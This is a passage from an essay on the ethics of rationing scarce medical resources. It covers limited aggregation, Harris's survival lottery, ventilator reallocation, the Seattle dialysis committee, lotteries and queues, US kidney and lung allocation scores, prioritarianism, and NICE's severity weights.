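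Comparing each claim only with claims in the opposing group avoids this result but creates another. Suppose ten people facing severe impairment narrowly outweigh one dying person. Then one person facing mild impairment joins the dying person, and a billion people facing mild impairment join the ten. The one added claim on the dying person's side counts because it is compared with severe impairments, but the billion added claims on the other side do not because they are compared with a death. The one added claim can therefore tip the decision towards the smaller group. Tomlin writes that he was prepared to accept this kind of view until he developed these arguments.

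Horton (2018), in *Always Aggregate*, argues that all limited aggregation views face a dilemma when choices are combined. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, illustrates the dilemma with hospital wards, where four lost limbs count as much as one death, four lost fingers count as much as one case of paraplegia, and lost fingers never count against a death.

| Choice | One option | Other option | Whom to treat |
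|---|---|---|---|
| Wards A and B | A: 1 death | B: 5 lost limbs | B |
| Wards C and D | C: 100 cases of paraplegia | D: 1,000 lost fingers | D |
| Merged wards | A and C: 1 death, 100 cases of paraplegia | B and D: 5 lost limbs, 1,000 lost fingers | Disputed |

The hospital would have chosen B and D when the choices were separate, so it seems obvious that it should treat them after the merger. But suppose one ward had at first held only the dying patient, and the other only the 1,000 people about to lose fingers. The hospital would have treated the dying patient. If 100 people facing paraplegia then joined him, and only five people facing the loss of a limb joined the other ward, it would be absurd to switch to the other ward. To avoid that absurdity, the hospital would have to treat A and C, the two groups it would not have chosen separately.

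Hart accepts this reversal and proposes comparing the most similar harms first. After the merger, the lost limbs are compared with the cases of paraplegia, which outweigh them, so nothing is left to outweigh the death. He compares the wards to football teams, where individually better players do not always make the better team.

Horton imagined someone choosing between A and B with one pair of buttons and between C and D with another, and objected that the right choice would depend on whether her arms were long enough to press two buttons at once. Hart replies that it depends on whether choosing B prevents her from also choosing C, not on the length of her arms. This answers the example, but it would make patients' treatment depend on how officials group decisions. A service that decided ward by ward would treat B and D, while one that had to fund whole hospitals might treat A and C, even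 though the patients and their illnesses were the same.

Horton has also argued against these views using cases that involve risk and several decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same problem arises without risk, and that the principles about choices over time that Horton relies on are at fault.

Real health budgets cause a further problem because a service can usually treat some patients with each condition. Tomlin imagines a dying patient whom a hospital can save cheaply, a group with severe impairments who are extremely expensive to treat, and a large group with mild impairments who are cheap to treat. The hospital will save the dying patient in any case. If her claim still prevents the mild impairments from counting, the rest of the money goes to the group with severe impairments, even though she has already been saved. If the mild impairments count once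 she is safe, this problem disappears, but officials then need a rule for cases in which they decide not to save her. Adding up every benefit avoids these reversals, but then enough headaches can outweigh a life.

### The survival lottery

In 1975 the British philosopher John Harris asked whether doctors should kill healthy people for their organs. In *The Survival Lottery*, one patient needs a heart and another needs lungs. They point out that killing one healthy person would save them both, and they propose a scheme to make this fair. Everyone receives a number. Whenever transplants could save two or more dying patients and no organs are available from natural deaths, a computer picks a suitable donor at random, and doctors kill that person. Patients who brought their illness on themselves cannot benefit.

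To use invented figures, suppose that 200 people in a population of one million die each year for lack of an organ, and that each donor could save two of them. The lottery would kill 100 people and save 200. The average annual risk of dying from organ failure or the lottery would fall from one in 5,000 to one in 10,000. Harsanyi's imaginary chooser would vote for the lottery. Someone who cares about equal chances might also vote for it, because chance already decides who gets a diseased heart.

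Some people would be worse off even though people benefit on average. A young woman whose risk of organ failure was only one in 50,000 would now face a one-in-10,000 risk of being the donor. She has the same complaint as the people who always live in the south of Taurek's island.

Harris answers the worry that the lottery would frighten people by saying that the risk of being selected might be smaller than the risk of dying on the roads. In *Utility and the Survival Lottery* (1977), Peter Singer responds to the charge that it is unfair to die because a computer drew one's number. He writes that it is just as unfair to die because one has contracted a kidney disease. Harris admits that corrupt programmers might misuse the scheme and that doctors would find it very hard to decide which patients were to blame for their own illness. These are good reasons not to set up a lottery, but they do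 not show what would be wrong with one that worked well and saved lives, and counting lives favours saving Y and Z.

The usual explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. Harris says that this begs the question, because Y and Z claim that doctors who refuse to save them kill them too. But he dismisses the distinction too quickly, since people rely on it in many other cases. Few would say that a surgeon who declines to work abroad is as bad as one who poisons a patient, even if someone dies in both cases.

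Norcross raises the harder problem of how much worse it is to kill someone than to let someone die. If killing one person is as bad as letting ten die, the survival lottery is wrong, since one donor can supply life-saving organs to only about eight people. But it would then be right to kill one person to save eleven by some other means. An absolute ban on killing avoids this conclusion, but it also forbids killing one person to save a million.

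Another objection is that the lottery uses people as a means. One test is whether the others could still be saved if the person who dies had never existed. In Foot's case, the five could still take the drug without David, so a rescuer who gives it to them does not use him. Without A, however, Y and Z would not have the organs they need. Y and Z reply that A's death is no part of their plan, and that they would be delighted if artificial organs worked as well. But they still intend to use A's body without consent, which seems wrong whether or not they want A dead.

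Someone might ask Y and Z why they do not draw lots between themselves, so that one receives the other's healthy organ and no outsider dies. They answer that using only sick people as donors would treat their lives as worth less than healthy people's. Harris concludes that critics may have to rely on the intuition that killing A is different. He also concludes that rejecting the lottery means that Y, Z and many others like them die.

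### Taking a ventilator from one patient to save another

Doctors face a version of this choice. BioEdge reports a case described by Noah Polzin-Rosenberg, who ran a training programme for emergency doctors in Rwanda. Both ventilators in his intensive-care unit were in use when a young woman arrived with severe internal bleeding. She would probably survive with adequate treatment, while one of the patients on a ventilator had a poorer prognosis.

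Suppose Ana is on the hospital's only ventilator when Ben arrives. Moving the ventilator to Ben raises the expected number of survivors from 0.5 to 0.9 but lowers the expected gain from 25 life-years to nine, so the hospital has a reason to move it only if it counts lives rather than life-years. The case for moving it is stronger if Ana needs a month of ventilation and patients like Ben need ten days each, because three of them could then use the machine in turn and 2.7 would survive on average. Indiana CTSI describes this argument and says it rests largely on the principle that withdrawing treatment is ethically no different from withholding it.

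The principle is somewhat persuasive here. If Ana and Ben had arrived together, a hospital that aimed to save the most lives would have chosen Ben, and it seems arbitrary to favor Ana because she arrived an hour earlier. A ban on withdrawal could also make doctors reluctant to put a patient with uncertain prospects on the last ventilator, in case someone with better prospects came in later. Some patients who would have recovered on the ventilator would then never receive it.

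BMJ's *Withdrawing ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) takes the opposite view and classes such withdrawal as active killing. It argues that doctors may give five available organs to five patients who need transplants, even if another patient in need dies as a result, but may not kill a patient to obtain the organs. On this view, giving a free ventilator to someone other than Ana is like giving the available organs to the five, while taking away the ventilator that keeps her alive is like killing a patient for organs.

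Opponents of withdrawal can add that the principle comes from ordinary intensive care, where doctors stop treatment because the patient refuses it or because it no longer helps. Ana has not refused, and the ventilator may still save her. Her prospects may even have improved since she was admitted, which would distinguish her from a patient who has not started treatment.

The comparison with organs is weak in one respect, because a doctor who moves the ventilator doesn't use Ana to save Ben. He could have had it if she had never come to the hospital. It is harder to say whether the doctor kills her. A stranger who crept in and switched off the machine would clearly be killing her. But the hospital owns the ventilator and its staff provide the treatment, so a doctor who switches it off may only be ceasing to help, like a lifeguard who leaves one swimmer to reach two others.

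Who owns the machine matters even more for people with disabilities who use a ventilator permanently. *Reverse Triage and People Whose Disabilities Render Them Dependent on Ventilators* (Emmerich and McConville, 2021) addresses the fear that hospitals would reallocate these machines too. Taking a ventilator that someone owns and has built her life around is much closer to taking an organ than reallocating a hospital's ventilator is.

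Even if withdrawing a ventilator is not killing, patients would have no security if they could lose theirs whenever someone with slightly better prospects arrived. Bentham thought people need security above all. A hospital can reduce this problem by telling patients at admission that ventilation is a trial, reviewing it on fixed dates and moving the machine only when the difference in prospects is large. A patient who will die without the ventilator is hardly free to refuse those terms, but she might have accepted them before she fell ill, when she did not know whether she would be on the ventilator or waiting for it. German lawmakers nevertheless voted in 2022 to ban withdrawing treatment from one patient to give it to another.

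## Equal chances: lotteries, queues and judgements of social worth

A ban on moving a ventilator protects whichever patient received it first, which makes the initial choice of patient more important. In Seattle in 1961, seven volunteers began making such choices for dialysis. Belding Scribner, a professor of medicine, had devised a plastic tube that stayed in a patient's forearm, so staff could connect people with failed kidneys to a dialysis machine twice a week for life. Far more people needed the machines than could use them. Because each patient needed one place, the volunteers could not choose between them by the rule of saving the greater number, which would have settled Taurek's choice between one and five.

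### How the Seattle committee chose

The journalist Shana Alexander (1962) described the committee in *Life* magazine. Treatment cost $15,000 a year per patient, and a two-year trial had room for ten. Doctors screened out unsuitable patients, and the committee chose among the rest. Its members were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. The county medical society had appointed them, and they served unpaid and anonymously. They asked not to know the patients' names.

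The doctors advised the committee to reject everyone over 45, because older patients tend to develop other complications, and to reject all children, partly for medical reasons and partly because they thought it would be a mistake to accept children and then have to turn away parents. The committee decided to consider only residents of Washington state, whose taxes had helped pay for the research. One member admitted that this was arbitrary.

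Before making that rule, members had agreed to weigh age, sex, marital status, number of dependants, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation, past performance and future potential. Alexander used their memories to reconstruct one meeting, at which they considered five candidates for two places. The banker suggested ruling out a housewife from Walla Walla because her husband could not afford to move the family to Seattle. Another member favoured a chemist and an accountant for their education. The surgeon was impressed that a small businessman was active in his church, and the labour leader wondered which of the men's widows would find it easier to remarry. They chose the businessman, who had three children, and an aircraft worker with six.

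The members disagreed about what to look for in a candidate. The lawyer thought a man's contribution to society should decide, but was not sure he would put a great artist ahead of a mother of six. The labour leader gave no weight to jobs or wealth and preferred religious people with large families, who he thought were less likely to give up. Alexander concluded that a candidate had the best chance if he had many children, had no money left and fell ill when few others were dying of the same disease. The surgeon told her that at its first meeting the committee had seriously discussed drawing straws.

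In 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, to patients with kidney failure, which largely ended the committee's task. Braio, in *Understanding Triage*, reports that early cost estimates were three to seven times too low. By 1987 the programme cost $2.4 billion a year, and kidney patients, who made up 0.25 per cent of Medicare's beneficiaries, received over 4 per cent of its payments. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to save thousands of lives & billions of dollars* (2026) puts the present cost of kidney failure to taxpayers at $52 billion a year. The funding removed the need to choose between known patients, at a large opportunity cost, but it could not remove the shortage of kidneys for transplant.

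### Points for merit or a draw

In 1969 the American philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed that committees continue judging patients, but by clear rules. They would assess each medically eligible candidate on five factors: the chance that treatment will succeed, life expectancy, family responsibilities, likely future contributions and past services. The two medical factors would together count as much as the three social ones. A lottery would then choose among the strongest candidates.

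In *Whose Life Should We Save When Technology Is Scarce?*, Rescher later restated the proposal for newspaper readers, writing that a mother of four must take priority over a middle-aged bachelor if all else is equal. He included the lottery because he acknowledged that any selection system is imperfect, but his plan allows for that imperfection only among the top-scoring candidates. If ten people compete for two places and the top four enter the draw, each of those four has an even chance. The fifth has none, even if she scored one point less than the fourth. The committee would be relying on its scores to exclude the fifth candidate while acknowledging that they are too imprecise to choose among the top four.

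In 1970, two theologians, Paul Ramsey and James Childress, argued that doctors should decide which patients could benefit from treatment, and that random selection should decide who among them received it. In a passage that Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, reproduces, Ramsey wrote that people should "stand aside as far as possible" from choosing who lives.

Childress, as Braio summarises him, objected to judging social worth on practical and moral grounds. He argued that no committee is free of prejudice, that nobody knows how to weigh a poet against a dentist, and that predictions of what people will contribute are unreliable. The Seattle committee's preference for churchgoers and scout leaders was good evidence for his case. One commentator wrote that "the Pacific Northwest is no place for a Henry David Thoreau" with bad kidneys. Childress also held that ranking patients by usefulness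 reduces them to their social roles and destroys their trust in doctors. He thought that losing a lottery would be easier to bear than being judged worth less than somebody else.

Childress's appeal to a veil of ignorance is less convincing. He claimed that people who did not know their own talents would inevitably choose random selection. But if all the candidates have the same medical prospects, a person behind the veil has the same chance of survival whether the hospital draws lots or picks the most productive. She might then prefer that it pick the most productive, because she would live among more productive people. The utilitarian Marc Basson defended this method in roughly that way. To resist this argument, Childress has to rely on his moral objection that a society wrongs its members when it grades the value of their lives.

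### Usefulness in saving others

Childress allowed exceptions for people indispensable to the community, such as a president in wartime. Rescher asked whether society should choose a brilliant surgeon over a skilled labourer, since the surgeon will save many other lives. This question conflates the value of the surgeon's own life with the number of other people who depend on her.

Suppose that a patient who needs dialysis is the only technician able to run a machine that keeps five other people alive. Treating her saves six lives. If the hospital can replace her in time, treating her saves one, and she has no special priority. Her education and character are irrelevant in both cases, so anyone who wants to save the most lives can give her priority when she is irreplaceable without ranking people by worth. Rescher's surgeon would get priority on this basis only if no other surgeon would perform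 her operations.

The wartime use of penicillin is the usual example of priority for usefulness. In the familiar version, American military doctors made the choice, but Howie (1979), in *Gonorrhoea a question of tactics*, gives a first-hand British account from his time as a deputy director of pathology at the War Office in 1943. Soldiers preparing to invade Sicily had caught gonorrhoea that older drugs did not cure. Howard Florey, who had led the development of penicillin, and the surgeon Hugh Cairns opposed giving them any. They argued that the army already knew it worked for gonorrhoea but still had to learn how best to use it on wounds, and that the families of wounded men would ask why "scallywags" were getting it.

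The question went to Downing Street. The file came back with a marginal note, which officials took to be Winston Churchill's, saying that the drug must be used "to the best military advantage". The general in charge decided this meant treating the soldiers.

Howie wrote from memory 36 years later, and the file has never been found. Florey told Howie in 1966 that he remembered the general's decision but had not seen the note. The account is therefore better evidence for the decision than for Churchill's part in it. It does not confirm the American version or describe a doctor passing over a particular wounded man.

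Nobody in this story thought that the infected soldiers deserved penicillin more. They were useful for winning a campaign rather than for keeping other patients alive, and no one could check how many lives their recovery would save. The more the idea of usefulness includes benefits like these, the closer it comes to Rescher's "potential contributions" and to the prejudices of the Seattle committee.

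### Broome on fairness

Most people feel that drawing lots is fair, but it is hard to explain why. In *Selecting people randomly*, the British philosopher John Broome (1984) argued that utilitarianism does not explain it adequately. If two patients would benefit equally, the total benefit is the same whether a hospital tosses a coin or picks the one with neater handwriting. A utilitarian can say that tossing a coin prevents favouritism and resentment, but choosing by handwriting seems unfair even if nobody finds out.

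In a later paper, *Fairness* (1990), Broome based his explanation on claims. A person has a claim to a good when others owe it to her, not merely when giving it to her would have good results. Fairness requires meeting people's claims in proportion to their strength. If a hospital has 60 doses and three patients whose claims stand in the ratio 3:2:1, they should get 30, 20 and 10 doses, so even the patient with the weakest claim gets some.

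A hospital cannot divide a ventilator among patients. Broome argues that each patient can at least have a chance of getting it, in proportion to the strength of their claim, so patients with equal claims should have equal chances. However, a large enough loss of benefit can outweigh fairness.

The theory does not determine how strong each claim is. Ana, Ben and Cleo might have equal claims because each will die without the ventilator, or their claims might be proportional to the life-years they can expect to gain (25, 9 and 25.6).

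| Method | Chance for Ana / Ben / Cleo | Expected life-years | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat whoever gains most life-years | 0 / 0 / 100% | 25.6 | 0.80 |
| Lottery weighted by life-years | 42 / 15 / 43% | 22.8 | 0.69 |
| Equal lottery | 33 / 33 / 33% | 19.9 | 0.73 |

The weighted lottery loses 2.8 life-years compared with treating Cleo, about half as many as the equal lottery loses, and nobody is without hope.

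### Objections to drawing lots

A lottery can still waste a scarce resource on someone who will gain little from it. Ramsey and Childress would reduce the waste by restricting the draw to medically suitable patients. But suitable patients can have very different prospects. Medical screening can also conceal other judgements, as it did in Seattle, where doctors excluded children partly to make room for parents.

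Others object that tossing a coin is a refusal to think. The rabbi Walter Wurzburger replied to views like Ramsey's that we "cannot abdicate this responsibility" and that random choice is hardly more humane. But people can have good reasons for not relying on their own judgement. A committee that knows it favours people like its own members acts responsibly when it stops assessing character. This is a strong reason to avoid judgements of social worth, but a weaker reason to ignore estimates of survival, which doctors can make with some accuracy.

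The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli reviewed the arguments for random allocation in 2022 and concluded that they justify it in fewer cases than their supporters think. He would normally give a life-saving resource directly to whoever has the strongest claim. Broome's view that a chance partly satisfies a patient's claim is also doubtful, because a patient who loses the draw gets no treatment at all. Still, the loser of a rigged draw has a complaint that the loser of a fair one does not, which suggests that a real chance is worth something.

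Fumagalli's advice is persuasive when claims clearly differ, but it gives little help when they are too close to rank, as with Cleo's 25.6 life-years and Ana's 25. Some pandemic guidelines use lotteries only for such near-ties, which is consistent with much of his argument but still leaves some decisions to chance.

### Why a queue is not a lottery

Childress accepted "first come, first served" as a form of random selection, but patients do not usually join queues at random. Joining early usually depends on having a doctor who notices the problem and refers the patient promptly. A long queue also favours patients whose illness progresses slowly enough for them to survive the wait.

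A queue can discriminate even when nobody jumps it, as the American waiting list for kidneys did. Patients who are not yet on dialysis start to build up waiting time when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below (a healthy adult has about 100). For years, laboratories used equations that raised the estimates for Black patients, and one common version multiplied them by about 1.16. With identical blood tests, a non-Black patient could therefore score 20 and start to build up time, while a Black patient scored 23.2 and did not.

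In 2023 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the national rules, required hospitals to request the missing waiting time for affected Black patients. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports a study that linked this correction to higher transplant rates. ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* puts the gain at 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings, but adds that rates have begun to fall again. Restoring waiting time does not help patients whose doctors never put them on the list. According to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*, the United Network for Organ Sharing, a contractor that helps run the system, is trying to get out of a proposed class action over the longer waits. It argues that its policy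 was "silent" on how hospitals calculated kidney function.

Queues do have advantages. Patients can check their place, and a queue can give weight to years on dialysis, a burden that may strengthen a person's claim. Since 2014, the kidney system has counted waiting time from the first day of dialysis, even if a doctor refers the patient much later. This removes part of the advantage of early referral.

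### Matching kidneys to patients

The 2014 rules also stopped relying on waiting time for the best kidneys. One index estimates how long a donated kidney will last, and another uses age, time on dialysis, diabetes and previous transplants to estimate how long a patient will live after a transplant. Apart from some groups with special priority, the 20% of kidneys expected to last longest go first to the 20% of adult patients expected to live longest. For the other kidneys, waiting time still determines much of a patient's ranking.

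Suppose one kidney will last 20 years and another eight, and one patient can expect to live 30 years and another eight. Giving the longer-lasting kidney to the patient with 30 years provides 28 years of use (20 + 8). Swapping the kidneys provides only 16, because one patient dies with 12 years of use left in the kidney and the other needs a new one after eight. In this example the patient with the shorter life expectancy loses nothing under the rule, but in practice the rule can lengthen that patient's wait, because a fifth of the kidneys go first to other people.

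Access to a transplant also depends on where patients register. To reduce this dependence, OPTN proposed in 2019 that kidneys be offered first to patients at hospitals within 250 nautical miles of the donor. Okada (2026), in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, uses a mathematical model to study what happens when regions merge their waiting lists. Merging wastes fewer organs, so every region could gain. But a utilitarian policy that treats all patients alike wherever they live may take so many organs from regions with many donors that patients there end up worse off than before. Okada proposes adjusting patients' priority so that no region loses more than it gains from merging. This gives up some equality between patients to keep every region willing to take part.

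In October 2024 the network removed the donor's race and hepatitis C status from the index of kidney quality. It had also planned to replace the remaining boundaries with a single score for each patient, but the responsible federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), paused work of this kind in 2025, according to its report *A Year in Review* (2026). HRSA was concerned about organs going to patients out of the official order.

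### The lung score

Lung allocation had already moved to a single score in March 2023. The previous system sorted patients into groups by blood type and distance, then ranked them within each group by a score that gave twice as much weight to preventing deaths on the waiting list as to survival after a transplant. The new score weights the two equally and measures survival over five years after the transplant instead of one.

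According to Valapour et al., the network set some of the weights by inferring people's priorities from the choices they made in exercises, and the researchers simulated different weights for urgency, survival and distance. Physician's Weekly reports that deaths on the waiting list fell by 36 to 47 per cent in these simulations.

HRSA's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* gives the weights in force since 7 May 2026 and works through several invented patients. Two of them compare as follows:

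| Factor | Maximum in 2023 | Maximum since May 2026 | Patient aged 16 | Patient aged 69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (days expected in the next year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.6 | 0.2 (347 days) | 3.2 (200 days) |
| Survival (days expected in the five years after a transplant) | 25 | 23.6 | 21.3 (1,650 days) | 16.4 (1,270 days) |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| Antibodies against donor tissue | 5 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0.4 |
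| Height | 5 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 0 |
| Has donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.7 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Distance from the donor | 10 | 15 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 67.6 | 40.7 |

The teenager comes first by a wide margin, although the older patient is much more likely to die soon. The urgency formula is 23.6 × (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1)/24, where *d* is the expected number of days, so points rise steeply only when death is near. Even if the older patient had only hours to live, their total would rise to just 61.1.

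Much of the teenager's lead comes from factors that are meant to equalise chances. Her antibodies rule out all but about one donor in a million, and her height and blood type rule out still more. If she does not get these lungs, she may never get another offer. If she had the older patient's points for blood type, antibodies and height, she would score 57.0, and the older patient would overtake her once *d* fell to about 20 days.

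The score therefore combines several rules that philosophers usually present as rivals. Points for survival promote total benefit, points for urgency favour the sickest, and points for blood type, antibodies and height help equalise patients' chances. The bonus for previous donors resembles Rescher's reward for past services, but it rewards only one easily verified act, and income, church attendance and education earn no points. Publishing the formula does not prove that the weights are right, but it lets patients see and dispute them, which was impossible with the weights the Seattle committee used.

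After the score took effect, fewer patients with blood type O received transplants, because they can accept lungs only from type O donors, while patients with other blood types can compete for those lungs too. The network gave type O patients more points that September. In November 2025, its board raised the weight for distance from 10 to 15 and cut every other weight in proportion. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) explains that shorter journeys should make allocation simpler and so reduce the number of lungs allocated out of order.

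The board also replaced the distance formula, so the effect on distant patients is larger than the change from 10 to 15 alone would produce. Under the 2023 formula, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor scored 2.8 points less than one at the donor's hospital. Now the difference is 11.3 points, more than the 9.2 points a patient gets for being expected to live only 100 days of the next year.

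Patients and surgeons objected in public comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. The directors of a lung transplant programme in Tampa argued that the change hurts older people with scarred lungs, who already score lower on expected survival and may need lungs from far away. Several commenters said OPTN's lung committee had unanimously opposed it. The board adopted the change as an emergency measure that lapses after twelve months unless it is made permanent.

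A scoring system cannot achieve its intended balance if the organisations that place organs do not follow its ranking. HRSA (2026) is preparing regulations that would let the US health secretary enforce some of the network's policies directly for the first time.

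## Priority to the worse off and to severe illness

The lung score gives extra points to patients who will soon die without a transplant. People may defend this because they want to make health more equal, or because they think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, however everyone else is doing. Health services that give extra weight to severe illness seldom say which reason they rely on.

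### Equality and priority

In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) distinguished equality from priority. He calls people telic egalitarians if they think it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. Nearly all of them also care how well off people are. They would rather have half the population at 199 and half at 200 than everyone at 150, because the gain is large and the inequality is small.

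Prioritarians hold that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". Parfit compares this with breathing at high altitude, where climbers struggle because of how high they are and would struggle just as much if nobody were lower down. Similarly, a prioritarian considers a patient's own level of well-being and ignores how it compares with other people's.

The two views usually recommend the same choice, because helping the worse-off person also narrows the gap. They differ when the gap closes only because better-off people lose. If inequality is bad in itself, then in a world where some people are blind, a natural disaster that blinded everyone else would make the world better in one way, although it would help nobody. Parfit calls this the levelling-down objection. In medicine, the objection applies to anyone who sees something good in withholding a drug from all patients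 because it works for only some.

The levelling down objection denies that universal blindness would be better in any way, so egalitarians cannot answer it by saying that the loss of sight far outweighs the gain in equality. Larry Temkin, an American philosopher, argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection. Some egalitarians point out that an outcome can be better in one way without being better for anyone, as when wrongdoers get the punishment they deserve. In *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012), Parfit accepts that such cases may exist, but thinks they do little to make universal blindness seem good in any way. He concludes that the objection has considerable force but is not decisive.

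Egalitarians can also avoid the objection by holding that inequality is unjust only when someone has wrongly produced or maintained it. They then have no reason to welcome the disaster, but they may also have no complaint about inequalities that arise naturally, which would include much illness.

### Adding up weighted benefits

A utilitarian adds up everyone's well-being, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ. A prioritarian first applies a weighting function *g* to each person's well-being and adds up the results:

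*g*(*w*₁) + *g*(*w*₂) + … + *g*(*w*ₙ)

The function always rises, so any benefit counts for something. It is also strictly concave, meaning it rises less and less steeply, so the same benefit counts for less the better off its recipient is. This goes beyond Bentham's point that extra wealth adds less happiness the wealthier someone is, because a prioritarian thinks that even an equal addition to happiness matters less if it goes to someone who is already better off.

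Suppose a health service can give 5 QALYs to someone who will otherwise have a lifetime total of 40, or 7 QALYs to someone who will otherwise have 70. If *g* is the natural logarithm, the smaller benefit counts for ln 45 − ln 40 = 0.118 and the larger for ln 77 − ln 70 = 0.095.

| Weighting function | 5 QALYs to the person with 40 | 7 QALYs to the person with 70 | Who gets the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
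| None (plain sum) | 5 | 7 | The person with 70 |
| Square root | 0.384 | 0.408 | The person with 70 |
| Logarithm | 0.118 | 0.095 | The person with 40 |

Logarithmic weights treat equal percentage gains as equally important. Five QALYs are 12.5 per cent of 40, so the better-off person would need to gain 8.75 QALYs for the two gains to count equally. The square root is also concave, but it gives the worse-off person too little priority to change the decision. Parfit admits that the view does not determine how much priority the worse off should have, and that people must use their judgement. Two prioritarians can therefore disagree about a patient even if they agree on every medical fact.

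The same method can rank the three patients who need a ventilator. If we count lifetime QALYs, treat the patients' past years as healthy and use logarithmic weights, Ana's expected benefit is 0.5 × ln(75/25) = 0.55, Cleo's is 0.28 and Ben's is 0.12. Ana comes first because she has lived the fewest years and stands to gain the most. If her chance of survival fell to 0.2, her expected benefit would drop to 0.22 and Cleo would overtake her, as she would under the QALY rule.

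### When only one person is affected

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, argue that prioritarians give the wrong answer when a choice affects only one person. In their case, as Porter (2012) describes it in *In Defence of the Priority View*, a woman has an even chance of developing a very severe impairment or a slight one. The very severe impairment would leave her unable to sit up for much of the time, while the slight one would limit how far she can walk. Before anyone knows which she will develop, she must take one of two treatments. One would reduce the very severe impairment enough for her to sit up, though she would still need help to move about. The other would cure the slight impairment.

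She is indifferent between the treatments, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve think a stranger choosing for her could reasonably be indifferent too. A prioritarian has to choose the treatment for the very severe impairment, in some cases even if she would prefer the other. Suppose the treatment for the very severe impairment would raise her well-being from 20 to 30, and the other from 80 to 100. Her expected gains are 5 and 10, but with logarithmic weights they count for 0.20 and 0.11. The prioritarian therefore gives her the treatment with the smaller expected gain, although nobody else benefits.

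Otsuka and Voorhoeve then imagine a group of people with the same preferences, half of whom will develop each impairment. They agree that everyone in this group should get the treatment for the very severe impairment, because otherwise some people would gain at the expense of others who are worse off. In the one-person case, by contrast, the woman who risks a loss also has the chance of a gain. Prioritarians apply the same weights in both cases, so they cannot explain why the answer should change. Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection is that prioritarians treat one person as if she were many, which reverses Rawls's complaint that utilitarians treat many people as if they were one. In *Equality versus Priority*, they conclude that egalitarian views better respect both the unity of each person's life and the separateness of different people.

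Porter is not persuaded that the answer should change. He finds it natural to protect the woman from the risk of a bedridden life even if she is indifferent, simply because that outcome is so much worse. Prioritarians who share his reaction can reject the intuition on which the challenge depends.

Parfit replies with a case about two strangers, Tom and Ted. One is at 10 and the other at 80, but nobody knows which. A rescuer can raise the worse-off man to 20 or the better-off man to 91. Otsuka would help the worse-off man. But Tom's prospects, an even chance of being at 10 or at 80, are the same as if he were the only person involved. If he turns out to be at 10 and gets no help, he can make the same complaint whether or not Ted is involved. Parfit therefore finds it hard to see why Ted's presence should change what the rescuer ought to do.

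This reply shows that Otsuka and Voorhoeve cannot rely on Tom's prospects alone. However, it is still odd for a doctor to choose a treatment that is worse on average for her only patient. *In defense of priority (and equality)* argues that prioritarians can escape the challenge, but only by giving up part of their case against egalitarians.

Ord (2015) takes the problem further in *A new counterexample to prioritarianism*, showing that prioritarians must sometimes choose an act that increases inequality, lowers total well-being and worsens everyone's prospects. For example, suppose two people face an even chance of both being at 10 or both being at 90, so each can expect 50. An alternative puts one of them at 40 and the other at 44, decided by a coin toss, so each can expect only 42. A prioritarian using logarithmic weights would choose the alternative, although it is less equal and worse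 for both on average. This choice looks less perverse given that it removes an even chance of both ending up at 10, but it also lowers each person's expected well-being by 8, and both may prefer to take the risk.

### How NICE measures severity

Health services cannot measure everyone's well-being, so they apply the idea of priority to illness. NICE defines severity as the future health that patients lose to a condition under current NHS care. It compares the QALYs they can expect with current treatment (*Q*c) with those that people of the same age and sex in the general population can expect (*Q*h), and calculates two figures:

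- Absolute shortfall = *Q*h − *Q*c, the number of QALYs lost.
- Proportional shortfall = (*Q*h − *Q*c)/*Q*h, the fraction of expected remaining QALYs lost.

NICE uses each figure to place the illness in one of three bands, then takes the higher of the two resulting weights. It multiplies the QALYs that a new treatment adds by that weight.

| Weight on each QALY gained | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall |
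|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 12 | Less than 0.85 |
| 1.2 | 12 to 18 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| 1.7 | At least 18 | At least 0.95 |

A drug that costs £40,000 per QALY is then assessed as if it cost about £33,300 at the 1.2 weight, or £23,500 at the 1.7 weight, which is below NICE's usual threshold. The weights rise in steps, unlike a prioritarian's smooth curve, so a tiny change in the estimated shortfall can add half a QALY to the value of each QALY gained.

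Three invented patients show how the two measures work:

| Age | Expected QALYs without / with the illness | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 42 / 25 | 17 | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| 60 | 16 / 2 | 14 | 0.88 | 1.2 |
| 80 | 6 / 0.2 | 5.8 | 0.97 | 1.7 |

The 30-year-old loses the most QALYs and so has priority under absolute shortfall, but proportional shortfall gives priority to the 80-year-old, who loses almost all of their remaining QALYs. Absolute shortfall favours younger patients because only they have many QALYs to lose. An 80-year-old with six QALYs to lose cannot reach the cut-off of 12, whereas a patient of any age can have the highest possible proportional shortfall.

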